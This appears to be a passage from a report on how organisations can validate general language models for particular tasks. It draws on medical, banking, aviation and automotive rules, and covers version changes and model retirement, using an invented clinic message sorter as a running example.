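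Fox works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, but the study didn't test any of its authors' products. Its most useful finding for buyers is how much the measured error rate depends on the evaluation standard. Giving the same model a more lenient instruction raised the share of candidates it accepted from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. If a clinic wrote "errors in fewer than 5% of notes" into a contract, a supplier could dispute almost any result unless the contract also specified what counts as an error and who decides.

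Error rates also depend on the unit of counting. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 50 doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in notes written by a language model. If a note has 20 sentences and errors occur in them independently, the share of notes with at least one error is 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^20, or about 26%, which is much closer to one note in three than the per-sentence rate suggests.

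A scribe's error rate also needs to be compared with that of doctors, whose own notes contain errors too. Another study that Fox and colleagues cite, written by a scribe company, found invented content in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' own notes on the same encounters. The measure was crude, since each note got a single yes-or-no rating. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make records more or less accurate. A hospital could find out by having reviewers apply the same written standard to both kinds of notes without knowing which is which.

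No such comparison would show how many errors clinicians catch before signing, and Fox and colleagues didn't measure this. A hospital could test its clinicians as the clinics might test their nurses, by planting errors in draft notes and counting how many the clinicians miss.

### Clearance for a particular claim

When a product does count as a device, the regulator judges it for a stated use. In early 2025, for example, the FDA cleared software from the company Aidoc that flags suspected rib fractures on CT scans so radiologists can look at those scans sooner. The software runs on Aidoc's own foundation model, CARE1. The clearance covers that function, not the model, so Aidoc had to seek further clearance to use the model to flag other conditions.

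A hospital that buys such a device has evidence about one finding, in one kind of scan, for one purpose. The hospital can't infer from this that the same model is good at finding tumors, or that it can replace a radiologist who would have read the scan anyway.

### The FDA's framework for AI in drug decisions

The FDA has also described how to build an argument from scratch for a particular use. In January 2025, it published draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance doesn't cover using AI to discover drugs. Even final FDA guidance isn't binding on companies, but they can learn from it what the agency is likely to ask.

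The framework has seven steps. One of the FDA's examples is a clinical trial of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. Participants have to stay in a medical facility after each dose, and the company wants to use a model to identify those who could safely go home.

1. **Define the question.** The company asks which participants have a low risk of the reaction and don't need inpatient monitoring.
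2. **Define the context of use.** It describes what the model will do and how people will use the output, including whether they will consider any other evidence. In this trial, the model alone would decide who goes home.
3. **Assess the model risk.** This combines the model's influence, meaning how much the decision depends on it compared with other evidence, with the consequences of a wrong decision. Both are high here, since the model decides alone and a participant could have a severe reaction at home.
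4. **Plan how to establish credibility.** The company describes the model, its training and test data, and how it will measure performance. The higher the risk, the more rigorous and detailed the plan must be. The FDA encourages companies to discuss it with the agency early.
5. **Carry out the plan.**
6. **Report the results,** along with any departures from the plan.
7. **Decide whether the model is adequate for that context of use.** If it isn't, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce safeguards, change the modeling approach, or reject or revise the use.

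This is close to Parker's view that people should judge a model only for a purpose, but it adds a way to decide how much evidence is enough, mostly through the third step. In another of the FDA's examples, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. A mistake could harm patients, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of the vials by other means, so the model has less influence and the overall risk is lower.

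The clinics could use the framework even though it doesn't apply to them. For example, they could reduce the sorter's influence by having nurses read routine messages within an hour. But the framework doesn't supply numerical thresholds, so two companies could agree that a risk is high and still disagree about whether to accept a 1% miss rate.

### A field trial in Kenya

Some of the best evidence for using a general model in routine care comes from a study at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Penda had built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained specifically for Kenyan primary care. Clinicians still made every decision, but the tool checked their electronic notes during visits and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for the most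 serious concerns.

The study compared clinicians with and without access to AI Consult across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians then looked for errors in the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if 20% of visits had contained a diagnostic error without the tool, about 17% would have contained one with it.

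The study by Korom and colleagues is much closer to the evidence a deployer needs than an exam score is, because it tested the tool with real patients and busy clinicians and compared it with the care the clinics would otherwise have provided. Korom and colleagues say the benefit depended on fitting the tool into the clinicians' workflow and actively encouraging them to use it. Another clinic network wouldn't get that workflow integration or encouragement just by buying access to GPT-4o.

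The study is limited evidence that patients benefited. There was no statistically significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterward. The physicians judged visits from written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the records more than the care. OpenAI helped conduct the study, and several of the authors worked there, so an independent replication would be valuable.

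The result also doesn't transfer to the message sorter. AI Consult gave clinicians a second opinion about patients they had just examined. If it missed a problem, the patient was usually no worse off than without it. A sorter that wrongly marks a message as routine can delay the patient's care.

### Disclosure rules for health software

US rules on electronic health records have gone further than device law by requiring some developers to disclose the uses they advise against. The Department of Health and Human Services certifies health record software, and hospitals and doctors need certified software to do well in some Medicare payment programs. A rule the department finalized in December 2023 requires developers who supply a predictive tool with their certified software to give users access to 31 pieces of information about the tool. The requirement took effect at the start of 2025.

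The list resembles a model card with legal force. It includes the tool's intended use, patients, users and role in decisions, as well as "cautioned out-of-scope use", meaning tasks, situations or populations for which the developer advises against using the tool. It also covers training data, tests of validity and fairness, and plans for monitoring and updates. The definition of a predictive tool is broad enough to include many products built on language models, whether or not they count as medical devices.

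If the clinics got their message sorter from the company that supplies their health records, they might learn from its disclosure that nobody had tested the sorter on messages from children or messages in Spanish. A separate software company wouldn't have the same duty to disclose. The rule also doesn't require a tool to perform well. A developer can comply by disclosing that it has done little testing, which would at least show the clinics what they had to test themselves.

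In December 2025, the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider plan to reduce the burden on software developers. Good documentation takes work, and a list of 31 items doesn't help a clinician who never opens it. Its more likely readers are the people who choose and test software for a hospital. Without the requirements, these buyers would again depend on what the developer chose to publish or agreed to disclose. The clinics could write the same items into their contract with the supplier, but a small group of clinics has less power than a federal regulator to insist on answers.

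## Validation in banking, aviation and road vehicles

Banks, aircraft makers and carmakers were buying components they couldn't fully inspect long before language models existed. A bank may use a credit model whose vendor keeps the code secret, and a carmaker may buy a chip that its supplier designed for dozens of different cars. Banks rely mainly on independent reviewers and comparing a model's output with what later happened. Aviation regulators want evidence of how engineers developed the component. Carmakers can buy a part that its supplier designed around written assumptions, but they then have to check that those assumptions hold for their car.

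### Model risk management in US banks

In April 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), jointly set out how banks should manage "model risk", the harm that can come from relying on a model. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) gives two main causes. A model may contain errors, or people may use even a sound model wrongly or misunderstand its limits.

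A bank might want to use a general language model to flag customer messages that report fraud. The guidance divides validation into three parts, and the bank would find some much easier than others.

| Part of validation | For a traditional credit model | For the fraud flagger (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Examine the mathematics, the choice of variables, and whether the data resemble the bank's borrowers | Examine the prompt and the developer's documentation, usually without seeing the training data |
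| Outcomes analysis | Compare predicted defaults with actual ones | Compare the flags with fraud that investigators later confirm |
| Ongoing monitoring | Check whether new products or customers have made the model less accurate | Do the same, and watch for changes to the model itself |

Back-testing, a form of outcomes analysis, compares a model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that its developers didn't use in development. It can overrate a pretrained model, because the training data may include those outcomes. For example, if a bank uses a pretrained model to judge a company's prospects from its 2023 accounts, the model may have learned from news articles that the company collapsed in 2024. The bank can avoid this by testing on events that happened after the developer collected the training data.

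The regulators also wanted "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. Validators generally shouldn't be people who built the model, use it, or have a stake in its approval. The full guidance from the OCC (2011) says feedback from users isn't enough, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them and may think a model is safe simply because its decisions look good for the bank. Developers are an important source of information, but the bank can't treat them as objective or rely on them alone.

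Validators also need the power to block a model's use. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should prohibit the model or allow it only under tight constraints until someone fixes them. If the bank can't complete the necessary validation before using a model, perhaps because it has too little data, it should document the gap, tell senior management and users, and add other controls. The OCC says this is particularly relevant to "the use of existing models in new applications", which describes almost every use of a general model.

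Buying a model doesn't reduce a bank's duty to validate it. GARP (2015), a professional association for risk managers, summarizes how a bank can validate a model without full access to the vendor's code. The bank can rely more on testing, analyze the model's performance using the bank's own outcomes, and plan for the model becoming unavailable.

The first kind of test is sensitivity analysis, which checks whether small changes to the input change the output more than they should. The fraud team could reword a message without changing its meaning. The system is unstable if it flags "I never made this payment" but not "this payment wasn't me".

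The second is benchmarking, which here means comparing the model with another model or data source. It works less well when the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose two language models each miss 5% of the messages that report fraud, and half of those misses are shared. Comparing the models would reveal only half of the first model's misses, because both models would wrongly agree on the other 2.5% of fraud messages.

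### The 2026 revision and its gap

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps the three parts of validation and the principle of effective challenge. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators say they won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, though they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

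The revision is still useful when considering a new task. The regulators say using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and recommend that banks consider further analysis of the new use and review their existing controls. They also want banks to monitor whether vendors' models "remain fit for purpose". When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, validators can use interpretability measures or comparisons with other models instead.

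However, a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance does cover other AI models. It would probably apply if the bank used a small pretrained model to turn messages into numbers and trained a separate classifier on them, but it wouldn't apply if the bank prompted a large language model to do the same job, even though the second system may be harder to understand.

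Despite the exclusion, generative AI remains subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. The regulators also planned to ask for public information on how banks use AI. By June, they had begun asking about it in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, got their own set of questions, documents and risk tiers in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

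The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework (OCC, 2026) has 16 components, beginning with defined purpose and permitted use. The OCC suggests judging a system's risk by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank gives it, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its sophistication. For example, a simple program that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

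According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document before deployment what the system is and isn't designed to do, which data it can access, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may also adapt its validation to systems that give varying answers or that vendors update continuously. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, so its influence depends on the questions examiners ask.

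### The UK principles

The UK has kept language models under its general rules. The Bank of England's *SS1/23* (2023), in force since May 2024, applies to all models that inform business decisions, including vendors' models, "regardless of technology". Its five principles cover identifying models and classifying their risk; governance; development and use; independent validation; and ways of reducing the remaining risk.

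The definition of a model covers qualitative output, such as text. The 2011 US definition covered only methods that produced quantitative estimates, so banks could more easily argue that a writing assistant wasn't a model.

The UK principles apply only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises these firms, excludes credit unions, insurers and UK branches of foreign banks. Smaller banks may find the principles useful but don't have to follow them.

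The Bank of England's *PS6/23* (2023) allows a UK banking subsidiary to draw on its parent group's validation of a model if certain conditions are met. Two subsidiaries could reasonably share tests of a general model's stability, for example. But if one used the model to flag fraud and the other to summarize loan applications, neither could rely on the other's error rate.

### How banks treat language models in practice

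Most large banks don't validate every language model they use. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) surveyed the industry shortly before the US guidance changed. According to the summary in *Risk Management*, only two of 13 banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated language models by default. The rest, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided whether to validate them based on the risk.

*Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that most banks classified Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, as a productivity tool rather than a model. They could then give it to staff without the validation that the 2011 guidance required for models. An AI head at a large global bank defended this, saying "You cannot validate a foundation model."

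Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, disagrees. He concedes that general models are hard to validate in the traditional sense. But he wants banks to classify both the AI system and each application built on it as models, and to validate them before use. He also recommends a library of approved prompts and considers human review the most important control against invented facts.

A bank doesn't need to test everything a general model might do before using it for one fixed task. The AI head is right that no bank can test everything, but the fraud flagger has defined inputs, two possible outputs, and errors that investigators can count. Copilot is harder to validate because each employee chooses what to use it for, so the bank doesn't know which tasks to test. Sharma's approved prompts would help by turning some of those uses into a list.

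A bank can measure a language model's error rate even though the model may answer the same question differently each time, a variability that is another common objection to using one. The variability does make individual answers less predictable. If the flagger will read each message once in use, the bank can test it by having it read each test message once. The share it gets wrong is an unbiased estimate of how often it will make mistakes, and repeated runs can show how much its answers vary.

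It is unclear whether the banks that validate language models get better results. The survey covers their policies but not their systems' errors, and Sharma says he based his recommendation on testing whose results are confidential.

### Requirements in aircraft software

Aircraft makers can't rely on outcomes as banks can, because they would have to wait for crashes to find out which software is unsafe. The worst failures must also be so rare that testing can't measure their rate. Regulators therefore ask for evidence about how engineers built the software.

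The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, sorts software into five levels by what could happen if it failed. At the highest level, a failure could cause a crash. Engineers start with what the aircraft needs, derive requirements for the software, break these into more detailed requirements, and write code to meet them. They keep a record that lets a reviewer trace each piece of code back to a requirement and each requirement forward to its code and tests.

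If no code implements a requirement, engineers have forgotten something. Code that doesn't trace back to any requirement is just as serious, because the software might do something that nobody intended or assessed for safety.

Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At the highest level, they have to show that each condition in a decision can affect the result on its own. Suppose software allows an action only if condition A is true and at least one of B and C is true. Four tests are enough:

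| A | B | C | Action allowed? | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | Yes | Starting point |
| False | True | False | No | A matters |
| True | False | False | No | B matters |
| True | False | True | Yes | C matters, compared with the previous test |

If the tests don't run some of the code, engineers have to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose.

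Testing every line of a neural network's code reveals little about how the network will behave, such as whether it will recognize a runway in fog. The code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a single image may exercise nearly all of it. The network's response to a particular image depends on its parameters, often millions of them, which engineers can't individually trace to requirements.

### Learning assurance

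The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed this problem in its guidance for machine learning. The second edition, published in March 2024, applies to systems that assist people or work with them, and it requires developers to fix a model's parameters before approval. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications based on this guidance.

EASA's approach, called learning assurance, aims to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will work well enough on inputs it hasn't seen. Because engineers can't trace individual parameters to requirements, much of the evidence concerns the data.

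The team first defines the **operating domain**, the conditions in which the system must work. For a hypothetical system that finds runways in camera images, these could include distance, light, weather and runway width. Dividing each into five ranges gives 5^4, or 625, combinations. Some may be impossible, but the team must consider the rest, including rare ones such as a narrow runway in heavy rain at dusk.

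EASA wants data that cover the operating domain, represent the conditions the system will meet, have accurate labels and come from a known source. Coverage and representativeness can conflict. If only one landing in 10,000 happens in a particular combination of conditions, a representative set of 10,000 images would contain about one example. The team may need to add more examples for training while keeping a test set that reflects normal use.

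The team must also keep its training and test data separate, show that training worked as planned, and verify the model again after installing it on the aircraft's computer. Changes made for installation, such as shrinking the model so that it runs faster, can alter its answers.

The clinics in the running example could borrow the operating domain without adopting the rest. They might divide messages by length, patient age and type of symptom, then check which combinations their test set lacks. This would show, for example, whether the set contains any short messages from older patients about dizziness, which an overall count of urgent messages would not show.

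### Pretrained models in aviation

EASA doesn't prohibit the reuse of trained models. In its 2024 guidance, it asks an applicant to assess whether the model's intended behavior, operating domain and performance suit the new application, and whether adequate documentation is available. If the model is commercially available, the applicant also has to analyze what it does, identify the functions the new system won't use and prepare to deactivate them.

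The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows how reused software can cause a failure through a function the new system doesn't need. Ariane 5's engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, including a function that aligned the guidance system before launch. The function kept running after liftoff, when it served no purpose on Ariane 5. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and one of the function's values became too large for its 16-bit format. The main and backup guidance computers both shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

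An airline that used a general language model only to sort maintenance reports would leave a great many of the model's functions unused, such as writing poetry, translating Finnish and giving legal advice. Engineers can restrict the model's output to a few labels, which keeps unrelated text from reaching mechanics. But they can't switch off the parts of the model that write poetry, because those parts may also help it read the reports.

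Documentation is an even bigger obstacle. EASA's approach depends on knowing where the data came from and whether they cover the operating domain, and a developer that trained a model on undisclosed text hasn't supplied that evidence. Fine-tuning on well-documented data only partly helps, because the model keeps much of what it learned earlier. A general model is therefore a poor candidate for functions whose failure could endanger an aircraft, even if it performs well in tests. It is a better candidate for work where errors don't affect safety, or where someone can reliably check the output before using it.

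### The safety element out of context

Carmakers face a problem closer to the clinics', because their suppliers often develop parts before knowing which vehicles will use them. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of a car's electronics, uses the term **safety element out of context** for a part developed without a particular vehicle system in mind.

The supplier assumes requirements that a future customer is likely to have. It designs the part to meet them, gathers evidence that it does, and gives the customer the evidence and the assumptions. The customer must then confirm that the assumptions hold in its vehicle. If an assumption doesn't hold, the customer can change the vehicle, have the part changed, or show that the difference does no harm.

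For example, a supplier might develop a pedestrian detector on the assumption that the camera sits between 1.2 and 1.6 meters above the road. A delivery van maker that wants to mount the camera at 2.2 meters can't rely on the supplier's test results, even if the detector is excellent, because pedestrians look different from that height.

The clinics' software company could describe its message sorter in the same way:

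| Assumption by the software company (invented) | What the clinics find | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Patients write in English | About 4% write in Spanish | Send those messages straight to a nurse |
| A nurse reads routine messages within four hours | Nurses read them by the end of the day | Change the nurses' routine or reassess the risk |
| Each message concerns one patient | Parents sometimes ask about themselves and a child | Test such messages separately |

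A list of assumptions is more useful than a list of forbidden uses because a clinic can check each assumption. If one is false, the clinic knows which problem it has to solve.

A general model, as its developer supplies it, doesn't qualify as a safety element out of context. For it to qualify, the developer would have to assume particular safety requirements and show that the model met them. A model card may contain test results and a recommendation to test the model in one's own setting, but that recommendation isn't an assumption that an integrator can confirm.

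ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, extends the automotive approach to cases in which a model performs badly even though nothing has broken. A team has to derive the AI system's safety requirements from what the vehicle must do, define the inputs the system will receive, manage the data from specification to maintenance, analyze possible errors and build an assurance argument. The developer of a general model doesn't know the vehicle's requirements, and the integrator usually doesn't know the training data, so neither can do all of this alone.

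An integrator could narrow this gap by adapting a fixed version of a general model to one job, such as reading temporary road signs. The integrator could then write assumed requirements for the adapted component and test it against them. This is easier with an open-weight model, because the integrator can keep its own copy unchanged. The integrator would still have to explain why the tests and fine-tuning data make up for what it doesn't know about the original training. That explanation is more plausible for a component that only suggests a speed limit to the driver than for one that controls the brakes.

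Carmakers can also add a guard, such as a simple system that brakes for an obstacle regardless of what the general model does. They then have to show that the guard and the model are independent and that a failure of the model can't disable the brakes.

### Proven in use

A supplier may argue that a part is safe because many people have used it without trouble. ISO 26262 allows such a **proven-in-use** argument under strict conditions. The part must be identical or very similar to the one in service, its new use must be comparable, and the manufacturer must have a reliable way of learning about failures.

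The standard also sets limits on how often relevant incidents may occur. For functions with the strictest safety requirements, the rate must be below one per billion hours, with 70% confidence. If incidents occur at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). The manufacturer therefore needs:

e^(−*rT*) ≤ 0.3, or *T* ≥ 1.204 / *r*

With *r* at one per billion hours, this comes to about 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would take three years to reach that total. If one incident occurred, they would need about 2.4 billion hours in total, or six years.

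Popular language models have far more users than that, so the amount of use isn't the main difficulty. The other conditions are much harder to meet:

- **The same component.** A developer may replace a model within months, and experience with the old version doesn't automatically count for the new one. A different prompt can also change the results.
- **A comparable use.** Millions of successful conversations about recipes and homework are weak evidence about chest pain. The guidance software lost with Ariane 5 also had a good record, but on a different rocket.
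- **Known failures.** A car's owner will probably report that the brakes have failed. Someone who receives a wrong but fluent answer may never notice.

Even a record from the same task can mislead when people report few of the failures. Suppose the software company tells the clinics that an identical sorter has handled 299 urgent messages elsewhere without a complaint. If physicians had checked every message, that record would have met the clinics' standard of 95% confidence. But if only one miss in 20 led to a complaint, a sorter that missed 1% of urgent messages would draw complaints for only 0.05% of them. The chance of no complaints would be 0.9995^299, or 86%, so their absence would be very weak evidence that the sorter met the standard. To reach the same confidence, the clinics would need to know the reporting rate and have a record of about 6,000 urgent messages without a complaint.

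A general model could not meet the standard's conditions through popularity alone. A narrow application might eventually meet them if its integrator kept the model and prompt fixed, recorded how people used the application and regularly checked a sample of its answers. By then the integrator would have measured the error rate directly, which is better evidence than an absence of complaints.

### The three sectors compared

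Banks can use testing to make up for some of what a vendor won't disclose, because many of their models make errors often enough to measure and cause losses that money can cover. Aviation regulators are much less willing to accept testing in place of disclosure when a failure could kill hundreds of people. Carmakers are in between, since they can accept a supplier's evidence only to the extent that its assumptions hold in their own vehicles.

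The sectors also differ in who makes the final decision. US bank examiners review how a bank manages its models but don't normally approve each one, whereas an aviation authority must certify an aircraft design. Compliance with ISO 26262 is voluntary in itself. US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, while in the European Union a government authority approves each vehicle type.

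| | Banking | Aviation | Road vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be known about the component | Its purpose, design, limits and development data, as far as the vendor discloses them | The requirement behind each function; for machine learning, also the operating domain and the origin and coverage of the data | The requirements and conditions that the supplier assumed, and the evidence that the part meets them |
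| What testing can substitute for | Some missing knowledge of a vendor's code and methods, if the bank uses its own outcomes | Very little of the development evidence for critical functions | Some of the supplier's evidence, if the tests match the vehicle's conditions; a long service record can also count |
| Who signs | The bank's management, after independent validation | The manufacturer declares compliance, and the aviation authority certifies the design | The manufacturer; in the European Union, an approval authority as well |

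## Keeping the argument valid when the model or its use changes

A change to the model, the prompt, the patients or the way staff work can make the clinics' test results out of date, and the clinics don't control all of these.

| Change | Who makes it | How the clinics would find out |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer or the software company | An announcement |
| Silent change behind the same name | The developer or the company hosting the model | Only by testing |
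| Retired model | The developer | A notice, or requests that start to fail |
| Edited prompt | The software company | A notice, if the contract requires one |
| New patients | The clinics | Their own records |
| Less careful checking | The nurses | By planting test messages |
| Spread to unapproved uses | Any of the staff | Usage logs |

New patients can raise the system's miss rate above its limit even if the software doesn't change. In the earlier example, a system missed 5.4% of urgent messages from a tenth of patients and 0.4% from the rest, or 0.9% overall. If a new clinic joins and that group's share of urgent messages doubles to 20%, the overall miss rate rises to 1.4%.

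### How much behavior changes between versions

A new version of a model can do better on average and still fail on cases the old one handled reliably. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured this for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since released newer models. They asked each model the same 900 public test questions 50 times, changing only the model name in the request. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

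| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

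Chance doesn't explain these shares. When Xu and Wu shuffled the answers between versions 1,000 times and repeated the analysis, they found no reliable changes. But they had deliberately chosen tests with many questions that the models got right only some of the time. On an easier task, fewer answers would probably change.

Part of the decline was in formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol's instruction-following score fell 3.9 points under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points when the scoring software ignored surface formatting. Formatting matters to the clinics because their software expects one of two labels and may fail to read a correct answer that includes an explanation.

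In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, partly because it had become less responsive to prompts asking it to reason step by step. The cheaper GPT-3.5 improved at the same task over that period.

### Changes behind the same name

Developers often offer an alias, a general name such as "gpt-5" that they can point at newer versions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas, compared tests of ChatGPT-5 under one such alias in August and October 2025. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as many harmful behaviors as helpful ones, and by October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, so a difference in test methods probably doesn't explain the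 change.

Companies can avoid aliases by pinning, which means requesting a fixed version by its full name. Pinning helps, but it doesn't guarantee identical behavior. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a dated version of GPT-4o showed a strong effect across eight runs in May 2026, but the effect disappeared in eight identical runs in June. The researchers saw a silent update as the only plausible explanation, though this is one case and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

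Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one measure of a pinned Claude model's bias had halved while a related measure stayed the same. Software around a model also affects its answers, so the weights may not have changed.

Outsiders can detect some changes cheaply. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that looks for prompts on which a model is evenly split between two or more possible first words. Even a tiny change to the model can change how often each word appears, so a monitor can request one-word answers and check whether the mix has shifted. The researchers checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the hosting company Together AI had publicly announced that it was redirecting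 requests for a small Mistral model to a different model. Detecting a change gives the clinics a reason to retest, but doesn't show whether the change does any harm.

### Pinning and retirement terms

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their models. All nine offered versioned names, and five of them documented versions that customers could pin. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one the developer had evaluated.

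Pinning also lasts only until the developer retires the version. The main developers currently offer these terms:

| Developer | Notice before retirement | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialized variants, and as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: notice on October 14, 2026, shutdown on January 14, 2027 |
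| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on November 23, 2026, retirement on January 22, 2027 |
| Google (terms from May 2026) | Announces a date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access a month before retirement | Gemini 2.0 Flash: retired on June 1, 2026 |

OpenAI may give less notice when safety or compliance requires it, and it is giving three months' notice instead of six for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic also publishes earliest possible retirement dates in *Model deprecations*, so a customer choosing Claude Fable 5.2 today knows it will be available until at least November 9, 2027. Cloud companies that resell a model may keep it longer or retire it sooner.

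An organization that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't have to stop using it when the provider retires the hosted version. OpenAI will shut down its hosted Whisper model in February 2027, but a hospital that has downloaded Whisper can keep using its copy.

Many software teams react late when a model is retired. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied changes to open-source software on GitHub and estimated that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Only about 40% of these late changes were repairs to working products, so not all of the programs had failed. Longer notice seemed to help. After one year's notice that an OpenAI service would end, only 13% of the changes were late.

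In about 8% of the genuine moves that Kim's team checked by hand, the software hid the error, and one program identified every dog as a golden retriever. A message sorter that responded to an error by marking every message "routine" would be far more dangerous.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A company that sells an AI medical device in the United States can get some future changes approved in advance. It submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. Once the regulator has authorized the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without a new application for each, as set out in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). If the message sorter were a medical device, the software company's plan might work like this:

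1. **Say what may change.** The company describes specific, planned modifications. It might propose to replace the model with a newer version from the same developer, and to edit the prompt only as far as needed to keep the two labels.
2. **Say how it will retest.** The plan's modification protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, according to the FDA's December 2024 edition. The company would specify the test messages, who labels them and how it compares the versions.
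3. **Fix the result that permits release.** For example, the new version must miss none of 299 urgent messages and flag fewer than 10% of routine ones.
4. **Assess the impact.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. A new model might miss messages that the old one caught, so a nurse might temporarily read the routine pile every hour.
5. **Follow the plan.** When a new version arrives, the company runs the tests and releases it only if it passes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission.

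The plan is harder to write when a third party makes the change. The software company can describe how it will test and install the next model, but not what the model's developer will change or how they will train it. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept "a newer version from the same developer" as specific enough.

Such a plan could work only if the company controls the date of the switch and can use both versions long enough to compare them. It fails if the model changes without notice, because the new behavior reaches patients before anyone can test it. The plan also can't keep an old model available, so if the replacement fails its test the day before the shutdown, the clinics need another way to sort messages.

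### A forced upgrade of the message sorter

Suppose the developer gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the sorter's model. To repeat the whole validation, each of the three physicians would have to label about 16,400 new messages. At 30 seconds per message, that would take each physician about 137 hours.

The clinics compare the new version with the old one by running both on the same 16,400 recent messages and labeling only those on which the two disagree. If the versions disagree on 3%, each physician labels 492 messages, which takes about four hours.

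This works because messages that both versions treat alike cancel out:

misses by the new version − misses by the old version = *b* − *c*

Here *b* is the number of urgent messages that only the new version misses, and *c* the number that only the old one misses.

Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Let *n* be the number of urgent messages in a sample, and *m* a version's miss rate. The variance of the estimated difference in miss rates is:

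- with a separate sample for each version: [*m*_old(1 − *m*_old) + *m*_new(1 − *m*_new)] / *n*
- with the same messages for both: [*p*_b + *p*_c − (*p*_b − *p*_c)²] / *n*

The rate *p*_b is the long-run share of urgent messages that only the new version would miss, and *p*_c is the share that only the old version would miss. If each version misses 0.5% of urgent messages and they share four fifths of their misses, *p*_b and *p*_c are each 0.1%. The paired comparison then needs about one fifth as many urgent messages as each sample in an unpaired comparison for the same precision.

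The clinics should decide before they start which results will stop the upgrade:

| Test | What the clinics do | What stops the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | Run the new version with the existing software | An unreadable answer that doesn't go to the urgent pile |
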